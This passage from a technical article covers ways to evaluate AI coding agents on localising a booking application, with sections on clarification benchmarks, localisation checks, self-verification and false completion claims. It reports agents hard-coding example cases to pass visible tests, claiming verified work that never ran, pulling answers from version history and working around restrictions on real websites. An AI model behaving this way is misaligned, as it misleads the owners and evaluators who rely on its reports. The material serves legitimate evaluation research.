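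SWE-Clar doesn't show whether these agents would have asked on their own, since their instructions required them to clarify important details. The 5% and 6% are low partly because the tests depend on details an agent could not guess, such as how to start the program. The agents also misunderstood some requirements that the client had fully explained. When a separate run quizzed them on these, they got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong, depending on the model.

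*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents did when different kinds of information were missing. The study ran 48 tasks at seven levels of information with five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. With full information, 76.5% of runs succeeded. Success fell to 12.5% when the goal was missing and to 19.4% when context, such as which source to use, was missing.

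When the request left out a restriction, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but succeeded in none, because the grader still enforced the restriction. That zero reflects the grading more than the agents. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered the agents' questions, success would have risen to 36.6% for missing goals, but only to 3.2% for missing restrictions. Agents seldom ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect, so the practice owner should state any prohibition, such as not touching the live database, even in the shortest request.

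The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full information but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when some of it was missing. An owner who chose an agent by its results with the step list could end up with one that does poorly when given only the goal.

An agent can't reason its way past some obstacles, such as a missing password or a broken service. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put such obstacles into repair tasks and found that agents kept trying long after the evidence showed that they needed help. A tool for requesting outside help cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. If the email server in the test environment rejects the agent's login and the harness has no such tool, the agent may waste hours on further attempts when it should ask for help.

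### Which choices the agent may settle

Whether the agent should ask depends on who has the answer and how hard a mistake is to undo. The agent can look up the German date format in CLDR, so asking about it only wastes the owner's time. The price the owner wants to charge in Cairo isn't in the code or any reference work, so the agent should ask.

| Choice | What a good agent does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
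| Date and number formats | Settles it | Locale data has the answer |
| Western or Eastern Arabic digits | Settles it and mentions it | Egyptian sites use both, and one setting changes them all |
| *Sie* or *du* | Asks, or uses *Sie* and says so | The owner decides the tone; a later change affects much of the German text |
| Currency of prices | Asks, and leaves euros in place meanwhile | A wrong price costs money |
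| Privacy notice and cancellation terms | Asks who will supply them | A translation does not make the terms fit German or Egyptian law |
| Changes to treatment names in the live database | Works on a copy and asks before touching the original | Other programs may depend on the names |

Formality is the least clear case. *Sie* is the safe choice for a medical practice, and an agent that stopped work to ask about it would be a nuisance. But a chain aimed at young athletes may well want *du*, and the owner may not read enough German to notice which one the agent used. The agent can solve this by stating its choice in one line of the final report.

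The legal text is different because a good translation can hide terms that are wrong for the target country. An English cancellation clause translated into perfect German looks finished, and a grader that checks only for leftover English would pass it.

### Grading a guess, a question and a stated assumption

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, uses a language model to sort responses to incomplete requests into three classes: the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. A localisation grader can use the same classes, but the marks should depend on who is responsible for the choice.

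| What the agent did | Date format | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sensibly and said nothing | Full marks | Half marks if it left the euros alone, none if it changed them |
| Chose, and stated the assumption | Full marks | Full marks if it left the euros alone, none if it changed the live prices |
| Asked | Small deduction | Full marks |

The exact marks are a matter of taste, but a lucky guess should earn less than a question. If the hidden tests expect pounds, an agent that silently switches the currency to pounds passes, and the evaluator learns nothing about its judgement. The evaluator can detect this kind of guessing by running the test with the same bare request from two simulated owners, one who wants euros and one who wants pounds. An agent that asks can satisfy both, while an agent that always makes the same guess fails one of them.

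Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, recall is the share of the gaps that its questions close, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the evaluator lists four things the owner must decide: formality, currency, legal text and the live database. The agent asks five questions. Two are about formality and currency, and the other three are about date formats, file names and the choice of library. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and Ask-F1 is 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. An agent that covered all four points by asking fifty questions would have perfect recall but an Ask-F1 of only about 0.15.

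The formula gives every gap the same weight, so missing a question about tone lowers the score as much as missing one about prices. It also gives no credit for stated assumptions, which are often the best an agent can do when the owner is unavailable. For the booking application, Ask-F1 therefore works better as a supplement to the marks for each choice.

The simulated owner has to stay consistent. The one in *Ambig-SWE* answers only from the full issue and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information. SWE-Clar has a separate supervisor agent check each reply before the coding agent sees it. Every answer is also a form of human input, so the evaluator should count and report the answers.

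An assumption the agent states should earn marks only if it is true and the owner can find it. If the agent reports that it kept prices in euros, the Arabic checkout page must show euros. An assumption stated only in a comment in one of a hundred changed files should count as unstated, because a practice owner would never open that file.

### Agents that start without a request

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a prototype called Super-agent on 31 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026), it monitors developers' group chats for coding problems and suggests solutions without being asked. Its router receives messages and events and passes jobs to separate workers, which can edit the code and submit the change for review.

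It is less clear how much initiative the agent takes. kv.by's *DeepSeek выпустила прототип открытого ИИ-агента для программирования Super-agent* says the agent starts a job when an authorised member of staff asks for one. Lebanon24's *DeepSeek تطلق وكيلاً ذكياً لمهام البرمجة* reports that preset rules determine which cases it may handle. If a receptionist wrote in the chat that Egyptian patients could not read the booking page, Super-agent might take up the problem. It is much less certain that it would infer the need for an Arabic version from the news of a practice in Cairo, when nobody had described the lack of one as a problem. DeepSeek has published timings on artificial workloads but no measure of how well the agent chooses its work.

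Benchmarks of initiative mostly test how well an agent finds faults. Li and colleagues found that, on a subset of Active-SWE's tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 59% of the bugs when given a report of each one and 26% when it had to find them itself. When they gave GLM-5.2 every source file in the project to review instead of the usual short list, its success rate fell from 15.0% to 2.5%.

In two small projects with ten known bugs each, GLM-5.2 fixed none when it reviewed the whole project at once. When it reviewed a few files at a time, it fixed 20% in one project and 10% in the other. An agent given only the news from Cairo has to consider the whole application with no fault to look for, so low scores on that version would not be surprising.

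*SWE-Prometheus* (2026) leaves more to the agent, which has to find out for itself what in a project needs improving, decide which weakness comes first, and justify its choice with evidence. This is close to the decision the Cairo message requires, although the weaknesses concern the project's engineering rather than its users' needs.

An agent that takes initiative has to find something to do and judge whether to do it. Bui and Evangelopoulos give a proactive agent four possible actions: notify, ask, draft a change, or stay silent. They found no public documentation showing that any of five widely used coding agents calculates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats staying silent as an option.

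Too much initiative also causes problems. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The news-only version therefore needs cases in which the right response is to do nothing. The evaluator could place the Cairo message among ordinary ones about holidays and opening hours, and give the agent a neutral standing instruction such as "You look after this application". In a second set, the message would say that a physiotherapist from Cairo is joining the London practice, which doesn't affect the software. An agent that proposes an Arabic version in both sets is reacting to the word "Cairo". The best response to the original message is probably to offer a short proposal or a draft on a separate branch, ask about prices, and leave the live site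 untouched until the owner replies.

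## Checking the localised product

Whichever request the agent received, it ends its run with a changed copy of the booking application and a message that German and Arabic now work. The evaluator has to check whether they do. The agent could have run most of the same checks itself, but the score should depend on the evaluator's checks.

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. A script compares two translation files in a second, while a native speaker may need more than a day to read everything in one language. The quick checks mostly cover code and files, so they can all pass while a patient in Cairo still sees an error message in English.

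### The build and the old tests

The evaluator first starts the application and runs its existing tests, known in coding benchmarks as pass-to-pass tests, to check that the English version still works. For example, a test that books an appointment and reads it back will fail if the agent has translated the status "confirmed". But an agent that changed nothing would also pass these tests, because none of them checks the German or Arabic version.

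The project in *All Green, Still Broken* had a far larger test suite than most small businesses do. Its application, an assistant for finding rental homes, served one European city and later added a second country with its own currency and language. The suite grew to 1,553 test cases in six weeks, about 10% of them on internationalisation, and every release had to pass it. In the same six weeks, the developers made 252 commits that fixed bugs and 272 that added features.

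They then sorted the fixes by where the bug arose, and placed 110 of them (44%) at four boundaries that tests of single components cannot cover.

| Boundary | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between parts that work separately | 35 | Budget buttons did nothing when a user clicked them |
| Between the server and a real browser | 29 | The server handled a pasted link correctly, but the page did not update |
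| Between the original market and another | 23 | A form rejected a value that was valid in the second country |
| Between one change and the whole system | 23 | An alarm mistook a planned increase in data for a fault |

A component test checks one part of a program and replaces everything around it with fixed stand-ins, such as a stored page for the browser or the original market's settings for the user's. Additional component tests use the same stand-ins, so they miss the same bugs. In the booking application, a form that accepts only British phone numbers could pass all its component tests and still reject the Egyptian numbers of patients in Cairo.

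The 44% is a rough figure, because a program sorted the fixes by keywords in their commit messages and nobody corrected the results. The developers call it a lower bound because vaguely worded fixes fall into a general group, but a keyword can also wrongly place an ordinary server bug at one of the boundaries. They studied only their own project, and they inferred from the categories, without checking each bug, that component tests would miss these bugs. The number of fixes in the second market, 23, also depends on how much work that market received. The six defects that reached users are firmer evidence, because all six had passed the whole test suite.

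### Complete files and missing strings

Next, a short script can check that every key in the English translation file has an entry in the German and Arabic files, and that every key the code uses exists. This catches errors such as a button that shows "booking.submit" instead of its label, but it misses text that the agent never moved into the translation files.

Suppose the agent moves 570 of the application's 600 strings into the files and leaves 30 in the code. It also moves 20 identifiers that patients never see, including the status "confirmed". The files now hold 590 keys.

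Recall = 570 / 600 = 95%

Precision = 570 / 590 = 96.6%

All 590 keys have German and Arabic entries, so the script reports that both languages are 100% complete. It can't detect the 30 missing strings because they aren't in any file, and it counts the 20 identifiers as finished translations. An evaluator who knows that the total should be 600 would conclude that 10 strings are missing, because the 20 identifiers offset 20 of the 30 missing strings in the count.

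Recall and precision can hide a serious failure. If the 30 missing strings are all the strings in the emails, the agent has missed the emails entirely while covering every page, so it is better to calculate recall separately for pages, server errors, emails and the database. Precision counts all 20 wrongly moved identifiers equally, although 19 may be names in a log and the other may be the status whose translation empties every patient's list of appointments. The evaluator should therefore list the wrongly moved strings individually.

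Both calculations need a correct list of the 600 strings, which somebody has to make by hand. Detectors that flag hard-coded text can't replace that list. *An Empirical Study of i18n Collateral Changes and Bugs in GUIs* (Escobar-Velásquez, Osorio-Riaño and colleagues, 2020) tested 31 Android apps with a tool called ITDroid and counted 21,744 hard-coded strings, or about 700 per app. ITDroid counts every piece of quoted text in the code, and the paper's example, "mileage-export", looks like an internal name. On the Java programs that Wang and colleagues studied, such a detector would have perfect recall but a precision of only 11% to 42%.

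### Placeholders and plural categories

Translation can damage the placeholders in a message. ITDroid removes tokens such as %s and %d before sending a string to the translation service, because they cause problems there. A script can compare the placeholder names in each English message with those in its translations, and would catch the agent that turned {day} into {tag}.

A script that checks placeholders should compare which names appear in the source and the translation, and ignore how often they appear. In the Arabic message for two appointments, the noun already means "two appointments" and the text needs no number, so a script that requires the same number of placeholders would reject correct Arabic. Comparing names also misses some errors. "Cancel '{service}'?" contains the right placeholder, but the apostrophe before the brace makes ICU print it literally. A translation that swaps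 the patient's name and the therapist's also passes, because both placeholders are present.

The plural check tests whether each of the 40 messages that contain a count has all six Arabic plural categories, so it catches an agent that copied the two English ones. But an agent could pass by putting the same phrase in all six, and the check would wrongly fail a label such as "Appointments: 5", which needs only one form.

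Formatting every message with sample values exposes most of these errors. For Arabic, the evaluator has the library produce each message for 0, 1, 2, 5, 15 and 100, one number from each plural category, and looks at the finished sentences. Stray brackets and missing names are then easy to see. Someone who reads Arabic still has to judge the noun endings, but they can write down the acceptable forms of the common nouns once, and a program can do the comparison.

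### Pseudo-localisation

The file checks miss the 30 strings that the agent left behind. Pseudo-localisation can find them, and the evaluator doesn't need to know a foreign language. It replaces the program's text with marked dummy text, and the evaluator then looks for anything without the marks. Escobar-Velásquez and colleagues describe it as common among practitioners, with usual variations that include doubling the length of the text and writing it from right to left. Apple's Xcode has built-in pseudo-languages for this kind of test.

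For the booking application, a program would read the English translation file, put accents on the letters, pad each message and enclose it in square brackets, leaving the placeholders unchanged. The evaluator would then open the application in this invented language.

| English text | On screen | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Book now | [Ƀööķ ñöŵ ~~~~~~~~] | The agent moved this string |
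| Cancel booking | Cancel booking | The string is still in the code |
| You have 3 appointments | [Ýöü ĥåvé ~~~~~~~~] 3 [åþþöîñţméñţ ~~~~~~~~~~~][š ~] | The program still glues the sentence together |
| Reschedule | [Ŕéšçĥéðüļé ~~~ | The button is too small, because the closing bracket has disappeared |

The padding has to be generous for short words such as "Reschedule". Doubling the text leaves room for "Termin verschieben".

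The test also exposes wrongly moved identifiers. If the status "confirmed" is one of them, the list of appointments is empty. The list would also be empty in German, but an evaluator might then assume that the patient had no bookings.

Pseudo-localisation finds problems only on screens opened during testing. ITDroid explored 31 apps automatically and ran on average only 23% of the methods (separate pieces of code) in each. Some text should stay unmarked, such as patients' names and the company's name, so the evaluator needs a list of exceptions. The invented language has no plural rules or date formats of its own, so those need other tests.

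### Formats in each locale

To check formats, the evaluator puts a known booking into the database and looks for it on the page. In German, an appointment on 3 April 2026 at 14:30, costing €45, should appear with the date 03.04.2026 or "3. April 2026", the time 14:30 and the price 45,00 €. This date is useful because the day and month are both below 13, so a program that swaps them shows a believable wrong date, 4 March.

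An exact text comparison would reject correct programs. Libraries commonly separate the amount from the euro sign with a no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space but is a different character. Arabic output may contain invisible marks that set the text direction, and it may use Western or Eastern digits. The test should remove the marks, convert the digits to one set and treat the two kinds of space as equal before comparing the text.

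It should also enter a birth date the way a German patient would type it, and check that the database holds the right day.

Testing time zones requires a date other than 3 April 2026, when Berlin and Cairo have the same time because German clocks have gone forward and Egyptian clocks have not. On that date, a program that wrongly converts a Berlin appointment to Cairo time would pass. With an appointment in January, it would show the patient 15:30 instead of 14:30.

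These tests cover only the values the evaluator thought of. They will miss a price that the agent hard-coded into one page unless a test opens that page.

### A patient in each market

The next check runs through a whole visit in a real browser. A script sets the browser's language to Egyptian Arabic, registers a patient with an Egyptian phone number, books the 14:30 slot, moves the appointment and cancels it. After each action, the script checks both the page and the database. It then repeats the steps as a German patient, and once more in English.

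The parts that patients see less often need the most attention. Two scripted patients should try to book the same slot, so that one gets the error message. The evaluator should start the reminder program without waiting for night and read the email it sends. A German patient should open a page just after an Arabic patient has viewed it, because a stored copy in the wrong language would appear only then. The script can also check that each page declares its language and direction in the HTML, since screen readers use the declared language to choose their pronunciation.

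The developers in *All Green, Still Broken* adopted much the same practice. They now count a change as finished only after running the real user action in a browser with no results, with many results, and along each path that ends in an error. They also added two checks to the build. One renders every screen for the second market and fails if it finds the first market's currency, city or language, and the other confirms that the first market has not changed.

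A check has to run where the bug occurs. In one case, a quoting error broke a step in a form, but only in a running browser. The bug came back after it was fixed because the tests never started a browser and so could not detect it. Overall, 107 of the 252 fixes (42.5%) changed a test file, but some of those changes may not catch the bug if it returns, so this is only an upper limit on how many bugs gained real protection.

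Such a script takes more work to write than the file checks and needs updating when pages change. It also has to find buttons without relying on their labels, which are now in another language. It can confirm that the booking exists and that no English is left in the confirmation, but it won't detect clumsy German or a button that covers the price.

### Measuring overflow and mirroring

*Effective Automated Repair of Internationalization Presentation Failures in Web Applications* (Mahajan, Alameer and colleagues, 2021) cites a layout failure rate of more than 75% among internationalised pages. The figure appears to come from a 2016 study by Alameer and Halfond, who examined 449 real pages and found that the failures ranged widely in severity. In one example from the 2021 paper, the Russian menu on a Twitter help page was too long, so its last link dropped to a second line and blocked the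 menu that opened from the first.

A program can find many of these failures without analysing an image. A script can read the width of each text and its box from the browser and list every text that does not fit. GWALI, an earlier tool from the same group of researchers, compares the relative positions of elements (above, beside, inside, overlapping) on the untranslated and translated pages and reports the differences. On 54 real pages, 91% of its reports were correct, it missed no layout failures, and it took an average of 9.75 seconds per page. It needs a correct English page for comparison and does not detect wrong or missing translations.

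This method fails for Arabic. ITDroid, which also compares positions, found only 2 cases in which an Arabic version was not mirrored. When Escobar-Velásquez and colleagues looked through the Arabic screenshots themselves, they found the fault in 15 of the 31 apps. ITDroid tends to miss it because the tool looks for elements that have moved, and on an unmirrored page they stay in place.

For right-to-left languages the check has to calculate where each element should be. If an element of width *w* starts *x* pixels from the left on a page of width *W*, its mirrored position is:

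x′ = W − x − w

Arabic reads from right to left, so the page layout should be mirrored. A menu 200 pixels wide that starts 20 pixels from the left of a 1,200-pixel page should start at 1,200 − 20 − 200 = 980 in the Arabic version. If it is still at 20, the agent has left it on the wrong side. Some elements, such as logos and video controls, are exceptions. The test also needs some tolerance, because a page that adapts its layout to longer text will shift by a few pixels.

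Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps*, studied 308 reports of display bugs that appear when a user changes a phone's settings. Thirty-five involved the language setting, and 19 of those involved a right-to-left language. Only 22 of the 308 bugs crashed the app, so a test that only detects crashes would miss the other 286. Their tool, SUDFinder, compares pairs of elements before and after the change, including their colours and distances. It made 129 reports on 29 apps, of which 98 were real bugs, a precision of 76%. Most of the false alarms were harmless changes, such as two labels that no longer lined up after the text grew, so a person still has to check the tool's reports.

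### What vision models see

An evaluator could instead show each screenshot to a model that reads images and ask what is wrong with it. This needs no access to the page's code and can catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for. The main weakness of current models is that they also report faults on normal screens.

*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested current models on 600 real Android screenshots, half of them with display faults. Gemini 4 Argon wrongly flagged 28% of the normal screenshots, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 53%. Their overall accuracy was 84% and 73% respectively, which implies that they caught about 96% and 99% of the faulty ones.

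Those results look worse in practice, where most screens are fine. Suppose the German and Arabic versions of the booking application produce 200 screenshots, 10 of them faulty. At these rates, Gemini 4 Argon would flag nearly all 10 faulty screenshots and about 53 of the 190 good ones, so a person would have to check about 63 screenshots to confirm 10 faults. Claude Opus 5.5 would flag about 111 screenshots. Checking only the flagged screenshots is still less work than checking all 200, but an automatic score that counted each flag as a fault would be badly wrong.

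The models do worse when they also have to mark the faulty element. In a separate test of text layout, Gemini 4 Argon found 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 32% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 72% of the faults and wrongly flagged 80% of the clean pages. Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of the words broken in the middle and 81% of the needlessly shortened labels, two faults that long German words are likely to cause, but only 17% of the labels whose letters touched. All the pages were in English, so the test did not measure detection rates for Arabic.

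Other results also suggest caution about relying on models to find layout defects. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Lens*, tested ten models on 4,759 Chinese-language pages. The models averaged an F1 of 20% on overflowing text and 31% on overlapping containers. A specialised detector in *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) did much better on Android apps in split-screen and folding layouts, where narrow windows squeeze text much as a long translation does. It found 72.0% of cut-off texts, 80.5% of overlapping texts and 86.8% of covered controls.

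The language on the screen may also matter. *MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about matching screenshots in six languages. The model scored 88.0% in English, 79.6% in French and 70.0% in Japanese. It is several generations old, and the test did not include German or Arabic.

A second screenshot for comparison probably helps. Huang and colleagues gave three older models only the screenshot taken after the settings changed, and between 9% and 21% of their reports were correct. One model reported a blank area as a fault in the dark theme when the app simply had no data to show. *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs* (Macklon and Bezemer, 2025) found that GPT-4o was best at detecting bugs in browser games and graphics when it received a fault-free screenshot along with a description of the program and of typical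 bugs, although its accuracy varied widely from one program to another. For the booking application, the evaluator can use the English version of each page as the reference. If a button was already cut off in English, a model that sees both versions can tell that the agent didn't cause the fault.

Testers should measure the layout before using a vision model to check it. Measurements can detect text that does not fit its box and menus on the wrong side, which leaves the model to look for problems such as a label that covers a picture or Arabic letters that fail to join.

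### Native speakers

Only a competent reader can tell whether the German sounds like something a medical practice would write. Native speakers of each language notice inconsistent terms, such as "Buchung" on one page and "Termin" on the next, a reminder that is rude in Arabic, or a cancellation clause that no German company would use. An LLM judge costs less, but in PolyWorkBench its scores showed little relation to the results of the program's checks, and nobody had established that it could grade German.

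The reviewers need to read the text on the page, where they can see its context. In *Detecting Localization and Internationalization Failures in Android Apps* (Felipe, 2025), a tool opens the app in each language and collects screenshots, and a human tester reviews them.

At a minute per text, the 640 German texts take nearly 11 hours to read and the 800 Arabic ones more than 13. Reading a random sample takes less time but is less exact. If a reviewer finds 5 faulty texts in a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. This may be enough to separate a good translation from a bad one, but it is far too imprecise to rank two good ones. A sample can easily miss rare and serious errors, such as a wrong instruction about payment, so a reviewer should read the booking, payment and legal pages in full.

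Reviewers miss mistakes too, and the evaluator can estimate how many by planting some. Suppose the evaluator plants 10 mistakes in the Arabic version, and the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 12 that the agent made. If the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer found about 80% of those as well, so the agent made about 12 / 0.8 = 15 mistakes in total. Planting only spelling mistakes would overstate the share the reviewer finds, because other mistakes, such as the wrong level of formality, are harder to notice.

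It also helps to mix in some professional translations without labelling them, as METR did with human patches. A reviewer who objects to one in five professionally translated sentences is probably stricter than the owner would be.

### Hidden tests and judgement

A hidden test has to accept any reasonable solution, including ones that the evaluator did not expect. A file check that looks for `de.json` would fail an agent whose library uses a different format, just as the test from SWE-bench Verified failed solutions that used another name for a function. The evaluator can specify the format in the request, which gives away part of the plan, or write a small converter for each common library.

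The other way is to test only what patients see. A script can visit the same pages in English and German and list the text that is identical in both. Apart from names, numbers and words the languages share, such as "Name" and "Online", whatever is on the list is probably untranslated. This does the main job of pseudo-localisation whichever library the software uses, although it can't show that a sentence was assembled from separate pieces.

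| Check | Can it be a hidden test? | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Build and old tests | Yes | Whether a change in the English version was necessary |
| Every key in every language | Yes, if the verifier can read the file format | Whether a text that is the same in both languages is right |
| Placeholders | Yes, with the same condition | Whether the values are in the right places |
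| Plural categories | Yes, by formatting sample counts | Which noun forms are correct |
| Pseudo-localisation | Yes, if the verifier can add a language | Which unmarked text is legitimate |
| Formats by locale | Yes | Which variants to accept |
| Scripted browser pass | Yes | Which steps every patient must be able to complete |
| Overflow and mirroring | Yes for measurements; vision models only as a filter | Whether a reported difference matters |
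| Review by native speakers | No | Tone, clarity, terms and legal fit |

For most of these checks, people can make their judgements before any agent starts. For example, an Arabic speaker lists the accepted noun forms once, and the test applies them to every agent and every repeat. Translations have to be read after each run, because each run produces new text. Reading ten runs in full, in both languages, would take about 240 hours, so it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and have reviewers read only the runs in which a patient can book an appointment.

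## Measuring whether the agent checks its own work

An agent can deliver a working Arabic version without ever opening an Arabic page, or it can open every page, overlook the same misplaced menu each time and report success. The evaluator's checks grade the finished product, so they don't show whether the agent tested it. The practice owner may read neither German nor Arabic and has to rely on the agent's report, so it matters whether that report is based on any testing.

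### What a check looks like in the trajectory

In a complete self-check, the agent runs the application in the new language, looks at the result, finds a fault, repairs it and looks again. Each step leaves evidence in the trajectory.

| Step | Evidence | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Run the product | A command that starts the application | A build that only compiles the code |
| Use the new locale | A browser session set to ar-EG, or a test patient whose language is Arabic | Opening the English page |
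| Look at the result | The page's text or a screenshot in the model's input | A screenshot in a folder that the model never opened |
| Find a fault | A message or an edit that identifies it | A rewrite that happens to remove it |
| Repair it | An edit after which the evaluator's test for that fault passes | An edit to the test |
| Check again | The same page, opened after the last edit that affects it | A look at the page before that edit |

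Agents can easily miss the last step, because a late edit can invalidate an earlier check. Suppose the application has 25 screens, or 50 across the two new languages. The agent opens 40 of them, changes the style rules that all pages share so that the German buttons fit, and then reopens 5.

Fresh coverage = screens opened after the last edit that affects them / screens in the new languages = 5 / 50 = 10%

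A count that ignored the order of events would give 40 / 50 = 80%. A program can calculate fresh coverage from the log of edits and page requests, but somebody has to decide which files affect which screens.

Coverage measures whether the agent looked, but an agent can take a screenshot of a broken page without noticing anything wrong. To measure whether it notices problems, the evaluator needs to know in advance what they are.

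### A trial with planted faults

The evaluator takes German and Arabic versions of the booking application that native speakers have checked, and plants eight faults in them. None of the faults breaks the old tests. The cancellations page stays in English. The evaluator then asks the agent to "Finish the German and Arabic versions of the application", which gives it real work to do and no hint that the finished part contains mistakes.

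| Planted fault | Simplest way to see it |
|---|---|
| The German booking page shows "{tag}" where the date belongs | Open the page |
| The Arabic menu is on the left | Look at a screenshot |
| The button "Termin verschieben" loses its last letters | Look at a screenshot |
| A patient with two appointments sees the Arabic noun form for 100 | Make two bookings and read the Arabic |
| The German form stores 04.03.1985 as 3 April | Submit the form and read the database |
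| The message about a slot that someone else has taken is in English | Book one slot as two patients |
| A German visitor receives a stored Arabic page | Open the page in Arabic, then in German |
| Egyptian patients get reminders in English | Run the reminder program and read the email |

The evaluator writes a hidden test for each fault and calculates two shares.

Found = faults the agent identified / faults planted

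Repaired = faults whose hidden test passes at the end / faults planted

An agent that identifies five of the eight faults and repairs four of them has found 63% and repaired 50%. The list of missed faults is more useful than either figure. If the agent missed only the last three in the table, it looks at pages but doesn't use the program as a patient would. An agent that rewrites the email template may also remove a fault it never noticed, so the evaluator should record these repairs separately.

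Two control runs help explain the scores. In one, the agent receives the list of faults. If it repairs all eight with the list but only four without it, its problem is finding them. In the other, the application has no planted faults, and the evaluator counts how many correct texts the agent makes worse. This second run is needed because an agent that rewrites everything could score well on planted faults while ruining good translations.

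So far the agent has been checking somebody else's work. To test whether it checks its own, the evaluator lets it do the whole localisation, pauses the run between two steps, and puts faults into files the agent has just written. The agent's earlier messages still describe the correct version, so it can discover the faults only by looking at the files again. The evaluator also has to put the faults into the version history, or the agent may notice an edit it never made. If the agent finds far fewer faults here than it did in somebody else's work, it is probably less critical of its own.

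The choice of faults affects the result. The best faults to use are ones that agents made in earlier runs, since people may invent faults that agents seldom make. The project's history must not contain the correct version, because agents have found answers there before.

### The gap between visible and hidden cases

Agents often have a few examples to check their work against. The difference between an agent's score on these examples and its score on new ones shows how far its checking went beyond the examples it had.

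Gap = score on visible cases − score on hidden cases

The benchmark *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) measured this gap for coding agents asked to build other agents. Ten "creation" tasks start from an empty folder. One asks for an agent that translates scientific PDFs and shows the original and the translation side by side. The coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases, and can submit its work for scoring and feedback up to ten times in eight hours. The evaluators then freeze the work and run it on six hidden cases. The requirement covers what the hidden cases test, but the two examples cover only part of it. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100, and a program that crashes or delivers nothing usable gets 0.

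The strongest builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 on the creation tasks. Eleven creation runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

In one of the eleven, Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that analyses databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for those examples. The visible score rose from 38 to 99 before ending at 96. On the hidden cases, five of the six runs stopped after 0.01 seconds with "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth looked for a table that did not exist. Feedback in the last round had already described the program as switching between fixed panels. An agent localising the booking application would do the same if it saw a test for an appointment on 3 April and wrote "3. April 2026" into the German page.

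A large gap does not prove that an agent failed to check its work. The hidden cases may be harder because they combine requirements in ways the examples do not. Selecting the runs with the highest visible scores also selects those that fitted the examples too closely.

Five other tasks avoid the first problem by drawing visible and hidden cases from the same pool. In these tasks, the builder improves an existing agent's score on a known benchmark. The improved versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. But the evaluators kept whichever round scored best on the visible cases, and in 19 of 25 runs that round beat the next best by at most one case, so some of the gain was luck. An evaluator can reduce this effect by grading the last version the agent submitted.

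Many of the failures on hidden cases were easy to see once the program ran. Of 270 recorded runs on hidden creation cases, 157 (58%) failed a basic validity test, nearly all because the program exited with an error or timed out. Nearly half of these crashed within one second, often because the program could not read its input. A builder that had tried its program on a third input of its own might have caught some of these failures.

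Reading the code would have helped much less. Wang and colleagues had a model grade the source code from every creation run without executing it. Programs that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 on this grade and the others averaged 45.8, excluding Qwen3.6, which was lowest on both measures. An agent that rereads its German message file has therefore done much less checking than one that opens the German pages.

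In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten runs on tasks that extend an existing agent, the final code still violated a requirement that the feedback had flagged. This is a good reason to score finding violations separately from repairing them.

In a smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the builder, providing two visible cases instead of none raised the average hidden score from 0 to 34.3 on PDF translation and from 4.2 to 33.5 on making slides. Adding two more cases did not help. Any checks the agent ran itself did not make up for missing examples. The practice owner supplies no examples, so unaided localisation resembles the condition with no visible cases, where the builder did worst.

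The builders in the main comparison were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek V4 models and Qwen3.6. The strongest models of December 2026 may do better.

### False completion claims

For the owner, the most important result of self-checking is a report they can trust. The false completion claim rate measures how often the agent says the work is finished when it isn't.

False completion claim rate = runs reported done that fail / runs reported done

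Suppose the evaluator runs the localisation job 20 times.

| The agent's report | Passes the hidden tests | Fails them |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 6 | 10 |
| "Not finished" | 1 | 3 |

The rate is 10 / 16 = 63%. An agent could lower it by rarely claiming to be done, so the evaluator should also report the number of runs in which the agent made that claim. Another useful figure is the share of failed runs in which the agent admitted that something was missing, here 3 / 13 = 23%.

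The rate also depends on what counts as failure. If one misplaced label is enough, nearly every claim is false. For the booking application, it makes sense to count a run as failed if it has a blocker, such as an empty appointment list, and to check smaller statements in the report one by one. A statement like "Reminders now go out in Arabic" can be checked without judging the rest of the product.

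AgentSWE used a narrower audit, which checked only whether the builder's own record of the run contradicted each final report. On the creation tasks, 23 of 42 final reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted 6 of them (26%). It contradicted none of the 19 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

The false completion claim rate would be much higher than that 26%. Only three of the 50 creation runs scored above 50 on the hidden cases, so at least 20 of the 23 completion claims came from runs that scored 50 or less. If passing required a score above 50, the rate would be at least 87%. Most of these builders had accurately reported what they did but had tested too little to know that their work would fail.

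In four of the six contradicted reports, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

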